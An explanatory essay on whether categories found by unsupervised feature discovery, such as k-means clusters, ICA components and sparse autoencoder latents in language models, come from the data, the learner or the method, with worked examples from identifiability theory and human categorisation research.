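# Do features found without supervision in neural networks reflect the data or the learner?

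## What unsupervised feature discovery is, and where a category can come from

Unsupervised feature discovery is the search for structure in data that nobody has labelled. A researcher gives an algorithm a collection of items, such as photographs, colour samples or sentences, and the algorithm returns groups of similar items, or properties that many of the items share. Biologists use such methods to group genes, and engineers use them to compress images. Researchers who study artificial neural networks apply them to the numbers that a network computes internally, to find out what the network distinguishes.

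In a supervised method, the user names a property, collects examples with and without it, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. This works only for properties that somebody has already thought of. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives this as a reason to do without labels, since nobody can presume to know in advance every property that a model represents and uses. But without labels, there are no correct answers to check the results against. Suppose an algorithm sorts a thousand colour samples into groups that look like red, green and blue. The groups may reflect the distribution of colours in the world or the way the algorithm measures the difference between two colours, and we can't tell which by looking at the groups.

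### Features, categories and clusters

A category is a grouping of inputs that a person, an animal, a network or an algorithm treats alike. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples, and models each feature as a function that assigns a number to every input. The two notions are close, since a cut-off on a feature's value yields a category. Neither notion is precise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature without committing to any, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still no satisfying formal definition.

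A category can come from the data structure, the learner or the discovery method. Data structure means the regularities in the data, chiefly which properties occur together and how often. The learner is the system that forms representations from the data, whether a child, a monkey or a neural network. The discovery method is the algorithm that extracts features from the data or from a network's internal activity. An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner or a discovery method to one solution rather than to others that fit the data equally well.

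The simplest discovery methods are clustering algorithms, and k-means is among the most widely used. Its user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the division of the points into k groups that minimises

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is a data point, μ(xᵢ) is the mean of the cluster that contains it, and the double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. J is the within-cluster sum of squares. The usual procedure starts from k guessed centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing moves.

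Four points at the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high are enough to show a bias in k-means with two clusters. If the left pair forms one cluster and the right pair the other, every point is half a unit from its cluster's mean, and J is 4 × 0.5² = 1. If the top and bottom pairs form the clusters, every point is a full unit from its cluster's mean, and J is 4. So k-means splits left from right. If the vertical axis is stretched threefold, as roughly happens when someone records the heights in feet and leaves the widths in metres, J rises to 4 × 1.5² = 9 for the left–right split but stays at 4 for the top–bottom split, so k-means splits top from bottom.

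Only the measure of distance has changed, not the four objects, and until somebody chooses a measure, neither split fits the points better. The starting guess can matter too. In the unstretched rectangle, suppose one centre starts at the middle of the top edge and the other at the middle of the bottom edge. Every corner is already nearest to the centre on its own edge, so the procedure stops at once with the worse split and a J of 4. Practitioners therefore run k-means from several starting points and keep the best result.

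### Sparse dictionaries and superposition

Clustering puts each item in exactly one group, which suits some material badly. A sentence can be in French, mention a dog and ask a question all at once. Dictionary learning drops the restriction. It models each item as a sum of a few elements from a large stock, the dictionary, and different items draw on different elements. (k-means is the special case in which each item uses a single element, its cluster mean, at full strength.)

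In work on neural networks, the items are activations. When a language model processes a token, which is a word or a piece of one, each layer produces a list of numbers, and researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The hope is that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving further along the direction means having more of the property. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is now the standard tool for finding such directions. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x, computes a longer list of coefficients z, and rebuilds x from them:

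z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here E is a table of learned weights, e and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary, one direction for each coefficient. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small on average over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction. The second term penalizes each active coefficient in proportion to its size, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. This penalty drives most coefficients to zero on any given input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this loss on small language models. They fixed the length of every dictionary direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the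 coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The list of features is longer than the vector it describes, which has 512 numbers in the smaller of their two main models. Many of the network's units, its neurons, are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to use the simpler method of reading neurons one at a time. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation: a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once. They trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored additional ones along overlapping directions.

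Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, so a positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. This readout fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If p is 0.01, that happens on average once in 10,000 inputs, and the expected squared error is 2p², or 0.0002. A network that stores one feature faithfully and treats the other as absent has an expected squared error of 0.01. The improvement depends on a nonlinear readout such as ReLU, because a linear one recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

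If trained networks do this on a large scale, older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot recover their features, because those techniques return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. An SAE can return many more. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million coefficients. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One coefficient in the largest SAE was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

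Templeton and colleagues call these units features. Many later writers call a unit of an SAE a "latent" and keep "feature" for what the network itself represents. The distinction matters here because it is disputed whether a given latent matches a feature of the network. Low reconstruction error does not establish a match. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in synthetic tests, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, that an SAE can rebuild its inputs fairly well and still miss most of the directions that generated them.

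### From data to label

A statement such as "this latent detects the Golden Gate Bridge" depends on the data, the network that learned from them, the discovery method that searched the network, and the person or model that named the result. Bias can enter at every step after the data.

Networks can rely on different properties of the same pictures than people do. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The fingers are in the data because people photograph their catch. The elephants are harder to explain. Hide and outline occur together in the photographs, and either would be enough to classify them, so something besides their co-occurrence must make the models rely more on hide.

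At the third step, the SAE is trained only on activations, which the network has already shaped. It also assumes that features are directions, that they add up, and that few are active at a time. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks whether strange behaviour in an SAE reflects the neural network or a distortion imposed by the SAE. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, argue that the choice of SAE design restricts which concepts can appear. Templeton and colleagues report that rarer concepts require larger dictionaries before a latent for them appears, so a missing latent may reflect only the size of the dictionary, not the model.

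Data also influence the features a second time, when researchers choose the text on which to record activations. Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lacked good latents for a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had them. They consider this dependence a defect in a method that researchers hoped would find a network's basic units.

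The last step is to label the latents. An SAE often has tens of thousands of them, too many to describe by hand, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes, so researchers use a language model. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adopted, the model reads passages on which a latent is active, writes a short description, and then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the auto-interpretability score. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from 0.57, for a description centred on the number 5, to −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", which is just as fluent a description but fails to predict the latent's activity. Cunningham and colleagues add that language models sometimes miss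 patterns that depend on the preceding or following token, so a latent can look meaningless because the model labelling it missed the pattern.

"The learner" is therefore at least two systems. The network learned from text or images, and the SAE then learned from the network. When a language model writes the labels, it is a third system with its own training history.

### The question as one about interventions

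Researchers who study human categories have faced a similar problem for longer. In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, Steels and Belpaeme distinguish constraints on colour categories that come from the body and its nervous system, from the statistics of the environment, and from the conventions of a community. They hold that, at least for artificial agents, all of these act together, and they built a series of computer models to separate the contributions. The same approach applies to neural networks. We can investigate where a category comes from by changing either the data or the learner, keeping the other fixed, and checking whether the category changes.

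A network trained on different data ends up with different weights, so keeping "the same learner" while changing the data has to mean keeping the same architecture, training procedure and random starting point. Changing the learner can mean replacing the network and keeping the discovery method, or keeping the network and using another discovery method. An experimenter who replaces both at once cannot tell which replacement changed the category. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a drastic change of the first kind, replacing the trained network with one that has random weights.

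Answering the question from the data, without experiments, would require features to be identifiable, meaning that the data and some stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. The assumptions matter a lot because without them the data generally fit more than one set of features. In the rectangle example, a rectangle 1 high with its vertical axis stretched threefold has the same coordinates as one that really is 3 high, so nobody who receives only the coordinates can tell which it was.

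The answer to both questions can also be yes. If the points form a rectangle of width w and height h, and the vertical axis is stretched by a factor s, the left–right split has a squared error of (sh)² and the top–bottom split has one of w². k-means therefore splits left from right whenever sh is less than w. In the original example, where w = 2 and h = 1, a stretch of 3 changes the split to top–bottom. Moving the right-hand points inwards until w is 0.5, without stretching, does the same (1 against 0.25). An experimenter who only stretched the axis would conclude that the categories depend on the measure of distance, one who only moved the points would conclude that they depend on the data, and both would be right. No percentage of the split can be attributed to the data, because the split depends on whether s, which is set by the method, is less than w/h, which is set by the points.

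Some categories withstand larger changes to the measure of distance than others. A stretch of 1.5 leaves the original clusters as they were (2.25 against 4), so an experimenter who tried nothing larger would wrongly report that the measure of distance is irrelevant. If the rectangle is 20 wide and 1 high, the stretch has to exceed 20 before the clusters change from left and right to top and bottom. Few people would choose such a measure without a special reason, so it is fair to say that this rectangle's left and right clusters reflect the data.

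## Why data alone do not determine the features

In the rectangle example, k-means could not select one split over the other until somebody chose a measure of distance. Mathematicians and statisticians have proved that several kinds of method, however ingenious, require such a choice. They have also identified some assumptions under which data do determine a set of features.

### Similarity and clustering

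We can group similar things by counting the properties that each pair shares and putting together the pairs with the highest counts, but only if we give some properties more weight than others. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that if every property counts equally, every pair gets the same count.

If predicates that are true of the same objects count as one, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates for three objects, a, b and c, because each predicate is either true or false of each object. The eight include one that is true of nothing and one that is true of everything. Every pair of objects shares two of the eight. For example, a and b share the predicate true of just a and b, and the predicate true of all three. With n objects, a predicate that is true of a given pair can be true or false of each of the other n − 2 objects, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Watanabe called this the theorem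 of the ugly duckling because, by this count, the duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, looks for the faulty premise. Shortening the list of properties may not help. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepted conjunctive properties such as "red and square" but no negative or disjunctive ones. Blumson argues that on this view each thing has at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson's own solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are, though the list of predicates does not determine those weights. If the predicate true of just a and b has a weight of 3 and every other predicate has a weight of 1, then a and b score 4 and the other pairs score 2.

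Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later proved a more general theorem that also covers Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not favour "green" over "grue".

Knowing how similar every two objects are does not determine how to divide them into clusters. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take a table of pairwise distances and return a division into clusters, and proposed three requirements. Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged. Richness means that every possible division is the result for some table of distances. Consistency means that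 shrinking distances within the returned clusters and enlarging distances between them also leaves the clusters unchanged. For any two of these requirements, some natural clustering method satisfies both, but no function satisfies all three.

There is a short proof. Richness implies that some table d₀ yields a separate cluster for each object, and that another table d₁ yields a single cluster. If we multiply d₁ by a large enough number, every distance in it exceeds the corresponding distance in d₀, and scale invariance implies that the enlarged table still yields a single cluster. But we can also get the enlarged table from d₀ by increasing only the distances between clusters, because each cluster in d₀ contains only one object. Consistency then implies that the enlarged table yields separate clusters, which is a contradiction. k-means with a fixed k avoids the contradiction because it always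 returns k clusters and so does not satisfy richness.

Ackerman and Ben-David reply in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the problem is how Kleinberg formulated consistency. If six tight clusters are arranged in three pairs and the pairs are moved far apart, the division into six is no worse than before, but a division into three may now be better. Because this is a change of the permitted kind, Kleinberg's requirement forbids a function to switch from six clusters to three.

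Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the requirements to measures that score a given clustering. Consistency then means only that such a change must not worsen the clustering's score, and the three requirements become compatible. Their proof uses a measure called relative margin, which takes one representative point from each cluster and divides every other point's distance to its nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the lowest average of these ratios that any choice of representatives gives, and lower is better. Rescaling does not change the ratios. Tightening and separating the clusters lowers them, provided that each point's nearest representative is in its own cluster. Any division into two or more clusters, at least one of which has more than one point, gets the best score if we set distances to 1 within its clusters and 10 between them.

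This reply answers the charge that clustering is incoherent, but it doesn't yield a single correct clustering. Another measure that Ackerman and Ben-David propose, weakest link, is the longest unavoidable step when moving between two points of a cluster through its other points, divided by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower is better. Suppose there are two parallel rows of ten points, with neighbours 1 apart and the rows 2 apart. The weakest link is 1/2 if each row is a cluster and 2 if the left and right halves are the clusters, so the rows score better. The halves score better under k-means, with a within-cluster sum of squares of 60 against 165 for the rows. The rows are more useful for finding roads in an aerial photograph, and the halves are more useful for deciding where to put two fire stations.

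### Recovering mixed sources

Clusters need not correspond to anything that existed before the clustering. In other problems, a definite set of sources produced the data, so there is a fact to recover. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the curve's mean to its standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and we cannot tell them apart from any number of tosses.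 A better estimation method would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when several sources mix. Let x = As, where s is a list of independent sources, A is a table of mixing weights and x is what we measure. Suppose that there are two sources, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

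which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now define u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and reverses one of them. Since u² + v² = s₁² + s₂², the new variables have exactly the same density, so they are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. We can build x from s₁ and s₂, or from u and v with different mixing weights, and the measurements have the same distribution either way. The same holds for every angle of rotation, and this is why we can recover Gaussian sources only up to a rotation.

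Other distributions do not have this symmetry. If each source is uniform between −1 and 1, the points (s₁, s₂) fill a square. In the coordinates u and v they fill a diamond, and u and v are not independent, because when u is at its maximum of √2, v must be 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence. If the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, there are as many measurements as sources, and A is invertible, then the data determine the sources apart from their order, sign and scale. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved versions of this result in the 1950s.

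Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities. After a preliminary rescaling, A can only be a rotation, possibly with reflections. Suppose that the entries of x = As are independent, just as the sources are. The log density of independent variables is a sum of terms with one variable each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. If D(s) is the table of second derivatives for the sources and H(x) is the table for the measurements, both are diagonal, and

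H(x) = A D(s) Aᵀ

where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. At a point where the diagonal entries of D(s) all differ, this equation can hold only if A does nothing except reorder the axes and flip their signs. Non-Gaussian sources always have such a point. For Gaussian sources the log density is quadratic, every diagonal entry of D(s) is −1 everywhere, and the equation holds for any rotation at all.

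Linear mixing is a strong assumption. The pixels of a photograph do not depend linearly on the positions of the objects in it. If x = f(s) for some unknown smooth, invertible function f, the guarantee no longer holds. Darmois gave the essential construction in 1952. Given people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with their percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so no information is lost. This gives two independent components, height and "weight for height". Starting from weight instead gives another such pair, weight and "height for weight", and we could equally start from any smooth combination of height and weight.

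*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; journal version 1999) generalised the construction and showed that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out an absurd consequence: if independence is the only criterion, any measured variable could count as one of the sources. Ruling out Gaussian sources no longer helps, because we can stretch and squeeze each component to give it any distribution.

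### The disentanglement experiments

Machine-learning researchers studied the same problem under the name "disentanglement". A representation of pictures is disentangled if each of its numbers follows one underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can guarantee this without inductive biases on both the model and the data.

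Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z. There are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. To construct one from the rotation above, we replace each factor with its percentile, replace the percentile with the corresponding value of a Gaussian, rotate the result so that every axis mixes with every other, and reverse the first two steps. This restores the original distribution because the rotation doesn't change the distribution of the Gaussians. If one world produces its pictures from z and another from f(z), the same pictures therefore appear equally often in both. As *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains, a representation that is disentangled in one of these worlds must be entangled in the other.

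This leaves open whether the biases of existing methods suit the pictures that researchers use. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, covering the most prominent methods and measures of disentanglement. The expanded edition, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covers more than 14,000 models and eight data sets. The methods did enforce the properties that their training objectives rewarded. But only some of the models were well disentangled, and there seemed to be no way to identify them without labels. Greater disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task. Better methods could change these findings, but the theorem applies to any method that makes no assumptions about how the data arose.

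In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) examined sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the same way. They trained small language models on three artificial languages: sequences of matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and a fragment of English. More than 99% of the strings the models generated were valid. They then trained many SAEs on the models' activations, replaced the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, and counted how often the output was still valid.

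For the arithmetic language, SAEs that keep only the k largest coefficients averaged 99.88% on reconstruction without normalisation (rescaling of the vectors), and 0% when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised. SAEs with the usual penalty on the size of the coefficients averaged 33.31% without normalisation. No setting was best for all three languages. Reconstruction scores don't measure which features an SAE finds, but the features varied too. SAEs of the first type often had interpretable latents, while those with the penalty consistently had none. The language models were tiny, with 128-dimensional activations, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones. But the comparison kept the data and the language model fixed, so the differences must come from the discovery method.

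### What extra information adds

The impossibility results for nonlinear mixing assume that the data points come in no particular order and have no accompanying variables. But recordings are ordered in time, and many data sets include such a variable, such as the place or conditions of each measurement.

In the Gaussian example, suppose that s₁ and s₂ both have variance 1 in the first minute of a recording, and that the variance of s₁ rises to 4 in the second minute. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of s₁ and s₂. It is 0 in the first minute and 1.5 in the second, so u and v are no longer independent and we can rule them out as sources. The second minute helps because the variances of the two sources change differently. If both had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at 0, and we would have learned nothing about the rotation from the second minute.

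Hyvärinen and Morioka extended this idea to nonlinear mixing in 2016. In 2020 Khemakhem and colleagues proved what Hyvärinen and colleagues describe as the strongest results of this type so far. Their proof assumes that the sources are independent within each segment of the data, that we know the segment boundaries, and that the sources' distributions belong to a standard family whose parameters change enough from one segment to the next. The data then determine each source up to a function of that source alone. The function need not be reversible, and in the simplest models we recover only the square of each source, which loses its sign. An observed auxiliary variable, such as a class label, can replace the segment number. Using a class label means the method is no longer fully unsupervised, but the time of a measurement is usually available without labeling.

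Text is also ordered, and Menon and colleagues reason that tokens in the same sequence share some underlying factors. They added a term to SAE training that uses pairs of such tokens. In their first experiments, changing a latent from an ordinary SAE had no visible effect on the language model's output, even when the latent was active only on adjectives. The new training often produced latents that did affect the output. They present this as a proof of concept.

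### When a sparse dictionary is recoverable

The ICA theorem above requires as many measurements as sources, but in superposition there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear identifiability theorem now under discussion for neural networks excludes superposition for the same reason. Sparsity can make up for the missing dimensions if few enough features are active at once.

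The easier problem is to find which features are active when we already know the dictionary. Suppose that at most K are active at a time, and that in any set of 2K dictionary directions none is a combination of the others. If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and a weighted sum of the corresponding directions would be zero. This contradicts the assumption, so the code is unique. Three different directions in a plane satisfy the condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2, when every point of the plane is a combination of any two of them.

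Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives a more practical condition. As O'Neill and Klindt (2024) state it in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, there must be roughly K log(N/K) dimensions, where N is the number of features and K is the number active at once, and the directions must not interfere too much. Ignoring a constant factor, 300 active features out of a million would need about 2,400 dimensions.

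O'Neill and Klindt also prove that an SAE falls short of the best possible recovery even where this theory guarantees that such recovery is possible. An SAE computes its coefficients in a single step, so before the ReLU they can vary in no more dimensions than the activation has, which is too few to get every sparse combination right. A slower method that searches for the best code for each activation does not have this limit. An SAE can therefore misidentify which features are active even when the activation determines them.

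Finding the dictionary as well is harder. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on a few lines through the origin, and those lines are the dictionary. If there are four features in three dimensions and two are active at a time, the activations lie on six planes, one for each pair. Each feature belongs to three pairs, so its direction is the line where three of the planes meet, while any other line of intersection lies on only two (barring special alignments). This works only if all the pairs occur. If features a and b always appear together, the data determine the plane that contains both but not their directions within it.

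Several papers from 2025 prove recovery under explicit assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) examines whether features are identifiable when they outnumber the dimensions, then proves that a modified SAE training algorithm recovers all of them if the data follow the paper's statistical model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts features as fully recovered if the SAE finds them in any order, even if some latents are unused. It assumes that all features activate independently and with the same probability.

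Features of real text cannot meet that assumption, because some imply others. For example, every passage about a spaniel is also about a dog. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "spaniel" as perpendicular directions of length 1, both with strength 1 on a passage about a spaniel. An SAE with one latent for each has a sparsity penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. It can rebuild the same activation with a single latent that points halfway between the two directions, at a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The second solution has a smaller penalty and is just as accurate, but its "dog" latent does not activate on spaniels. Researchers call this absorption. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the sparsity objective causes absorption whenever features form a hierarchy, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE does not prevent it.

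It is less clear which assumptions real activations do meet. Text has an order, so the time-based results could apply, but it does not come divided into segments with the required properties. Sparsity is plausible, but the small number of active latents in an SAE is weak evidence for it, since the training penalty would reduce that number even if the underlying features were not sparse. The assumption that each feature is a single direction is disputed. Some features of language models seem to form circles, though Shi and colleagues note that a circle can also result when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features. They conclude that researchers have to check separately whether a recovery guarantee covers the features they are studying and the method they are using.

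### Whether the resulting features are arbitrary

Although some bias is needed to find the features, the data still constrain them. The theorems compare only solutions that fit the data equally well, and the data rule out all the others. For example, Gaussian measurements determine their covariances. If there are fewer sources than measurements, the measurements can also determine the subspace that the sources span, leaving only the choice of axes within it open.

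The choice among the remaining solutions then depends on a bias, and that choice can be correct. Suppose that two people read unrelated texts aloud, so that their voices are independent, and that two microphones each pick up both voices. Sound waves add up almost linearly, and speech is far from Gaussian. If echoes and delays are small, ICA's assumptions match how the recording was made, and the components it finds are the two voices. This result depends on a bias, but it is not arbitrary. If the same people hold a conversation, one tends to be silent while the other speaks, so their voices are no longer independent and the same bias is less trustworthy.

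Even with a well-chosen bias, a learner may recover something other than the variables at the start of the process that generated the data. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of latent representations?*, simulated gene-activity data through a chain of hidden variables. SAEs recovered the measured variables and the hidden variables directly behind them almost perfectly, but no single latent corresponded to the random variables at the start of the chain.

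Data can sometimes provide evidence against a learner's bias. In linear independent component analysis (ICA), if no unmixing of the measurements gives independent components, the model is wrong. In the nonlinear case, we can always construct independent components, so finding them is not evidence that independent sources produced the data. Low reconstruction error is likewise not evidence that the assumptions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) hold. Evidence that an SAE's bias suits a network has to come from elsewhere, for instance from experiments in which researchers plant the features and so know what the SAE should find.

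## How correlations in the data become categories

Real objects have only some of the logically possible combinations of properties. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, and creatures with fur usually don't. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that everyday human categories follow such correlations. They were replying to a view, then common in psychology and anthropology, that children perceive the world as a continuum and learn from other people where to divide it. They thought this view would be reasonable only if every attribute occurred equally often with every other.

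### Basic-level objects

A kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture. Rosch and colleagues predicted that one level of such a hierarchy, which they called the basic level, would best match the correlations between attributes. They measured this with cue validity, the probability that something with a given attribute belongs to the category. A category's total cue validity is the sum over its attributes. Furniture has a low total because pieces of furniture, such as lamps and tables, have little in common. Kitchen chairs have a low total because they share most of their attributes with other chairs. Chairs have many attributes in common that other furniture lacks, so "chair" should be at the basic level.

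To test this, they gave 200 students the names of objects from nine taxonomies and 75 seconds per name to list attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Furniture had 3 attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs averaged 9.0, and more specific objects such as desk lamps and kitchen chairs averaged 10.3. In the other five non-biological taxonomies, the number of attributes also rose more between the first and second levels than between the second and third.

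The results for living things did not fit the prediction. Based on anthropologists' work on plant names, the experimenters had expected oak, trout and sparrow to be at the basic level. But the students listed 9 attributes for "tree" and only slightly more, 10.3 on average, for maple, birch and oak, so their basic level seemed to be "tree". In a later experiment, students named 54 pictures of objects from the same taxonomies, and 1,595 of the 1,618 names they gave were at the basic level. A separate check found that similar students knew all the more general names and most of the more specific ones, so the students were not using basic-level names for lack of other words.

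Lists of attributes could reflect what people know about objects as much as the objects themselves. As a partial check, two other people looked at 20 actual examples of each of nine kinds of object, including chairs and birds, and listed their attributes. Their lists agreed almost perfectly with those that students had written from memory. The result is therefore unlikely to come from how people store names, although people still chose which attributes to list. One student, a former airplane mechanic, listed many more attributes than the others, pictured planes from below, and distinguished several types where the others had only "airplane".

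The mechanic and the other students lived among the same airplanes, so the difference between their categories must come from the learner. His categories also followed correlations, but included some among parts that most people never see. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people can ignore or exaggerate the correlations in the world but cannot create them. Two years later, in *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch limited the claim to the "perceived world" and granted that attributes are partly constructs of the perceiver. We may count wings as a separate part of an animal partly because we already have the category "bird". Tanaka and Taylor (1991) examined how far the basic level depends on the world and how far on the perceiver's mind.

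### How a network learns the strongest correlations first

None of this explains how a learner finds the clusters. The task seems circular, because we need to know which things are birds to find out which attributes matter for birds, and vice versa. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli proved in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) that a very simple network can learn both at once.

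The network receives the identity of an item and has to predict the item's properties. It has one input unit for each item, a layer of hidden units, and one output unit for each property. Its prediction is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x identifies the item, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights into and out of the hidden layer. The training data include the properties but no category labels. Since each item activates only its own input unit, the network starts with no reason to treat a canary as more like a salmon than like an oak.

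Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with four items and seven properties. Giving the shared properties plausible names, we can write the data as follows:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

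A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, writes any such table as a sum of modes:

s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

In each mode, v assigns a number to every item and u assigns one to every property. The singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data.

We can find the modes by counting shared properties. Each item has 3 properties and shares 2 of them with its partner (the other animal or the other plant) and 1 with each of the remaining items. We give each item a weight. Then, for each item, we multiply every item's weight by the number of properties it shares with that item (3 for the item itself) and add up the results. If the sums equal the original weights multiplied by a constant, the weights form a mode and the constant is s².

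If every weight is 1, each sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. If the animals have a weight of 1 and the plants −1, the canary's sum is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. If the canary has a weight of 1, the salmon −1 and the plants 0, the canary's sum is 3 − 2 = 1, and contrasting oak with rose in the same way also gives 1. The squared singular values are therefore 7 for what all four items share, 3 for the distinction between animals and plants, and 1 for the distinction within each pair.

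Now let a be the strength of one mode in the network's own map from items to properties. If training starts from small random weights and proceeds in small steps, each mode grows almost independently of the others, according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ depends on the learning rate. The factor s − a means that growth stops when the mode has reached its strength in the data. The other factor, a, is there because a mode has to pass through both layers. The correction to the weights in one layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so learning is slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow. If a starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of s is about

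t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to the singular value. If we take the table above as the correlations and set ε = 0.0001, the network needs 3.8τ to learn what all the items share, 5.6τ to separate animals from plants, and 9.2τ to separate the members of each pair. At each stage, v contains the items' places in the category and u contains the properties that matter for it, so neither has to be learned first.

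To see how much of this comes from the data, we can change the table and keep the network the same. Suppose that the canary and the oak share one of the two pair properties, and the salmon and the rose share the other. The squared singular values are still 7, 3, 1 and 1, and the network learns just as fast as before. But the second mode now has a weight of 1 for the canary and the oak and −1 for the salmon and the rose. The same network therefore separates canary and oak from salmon and rose when it previously separated animals from plants.

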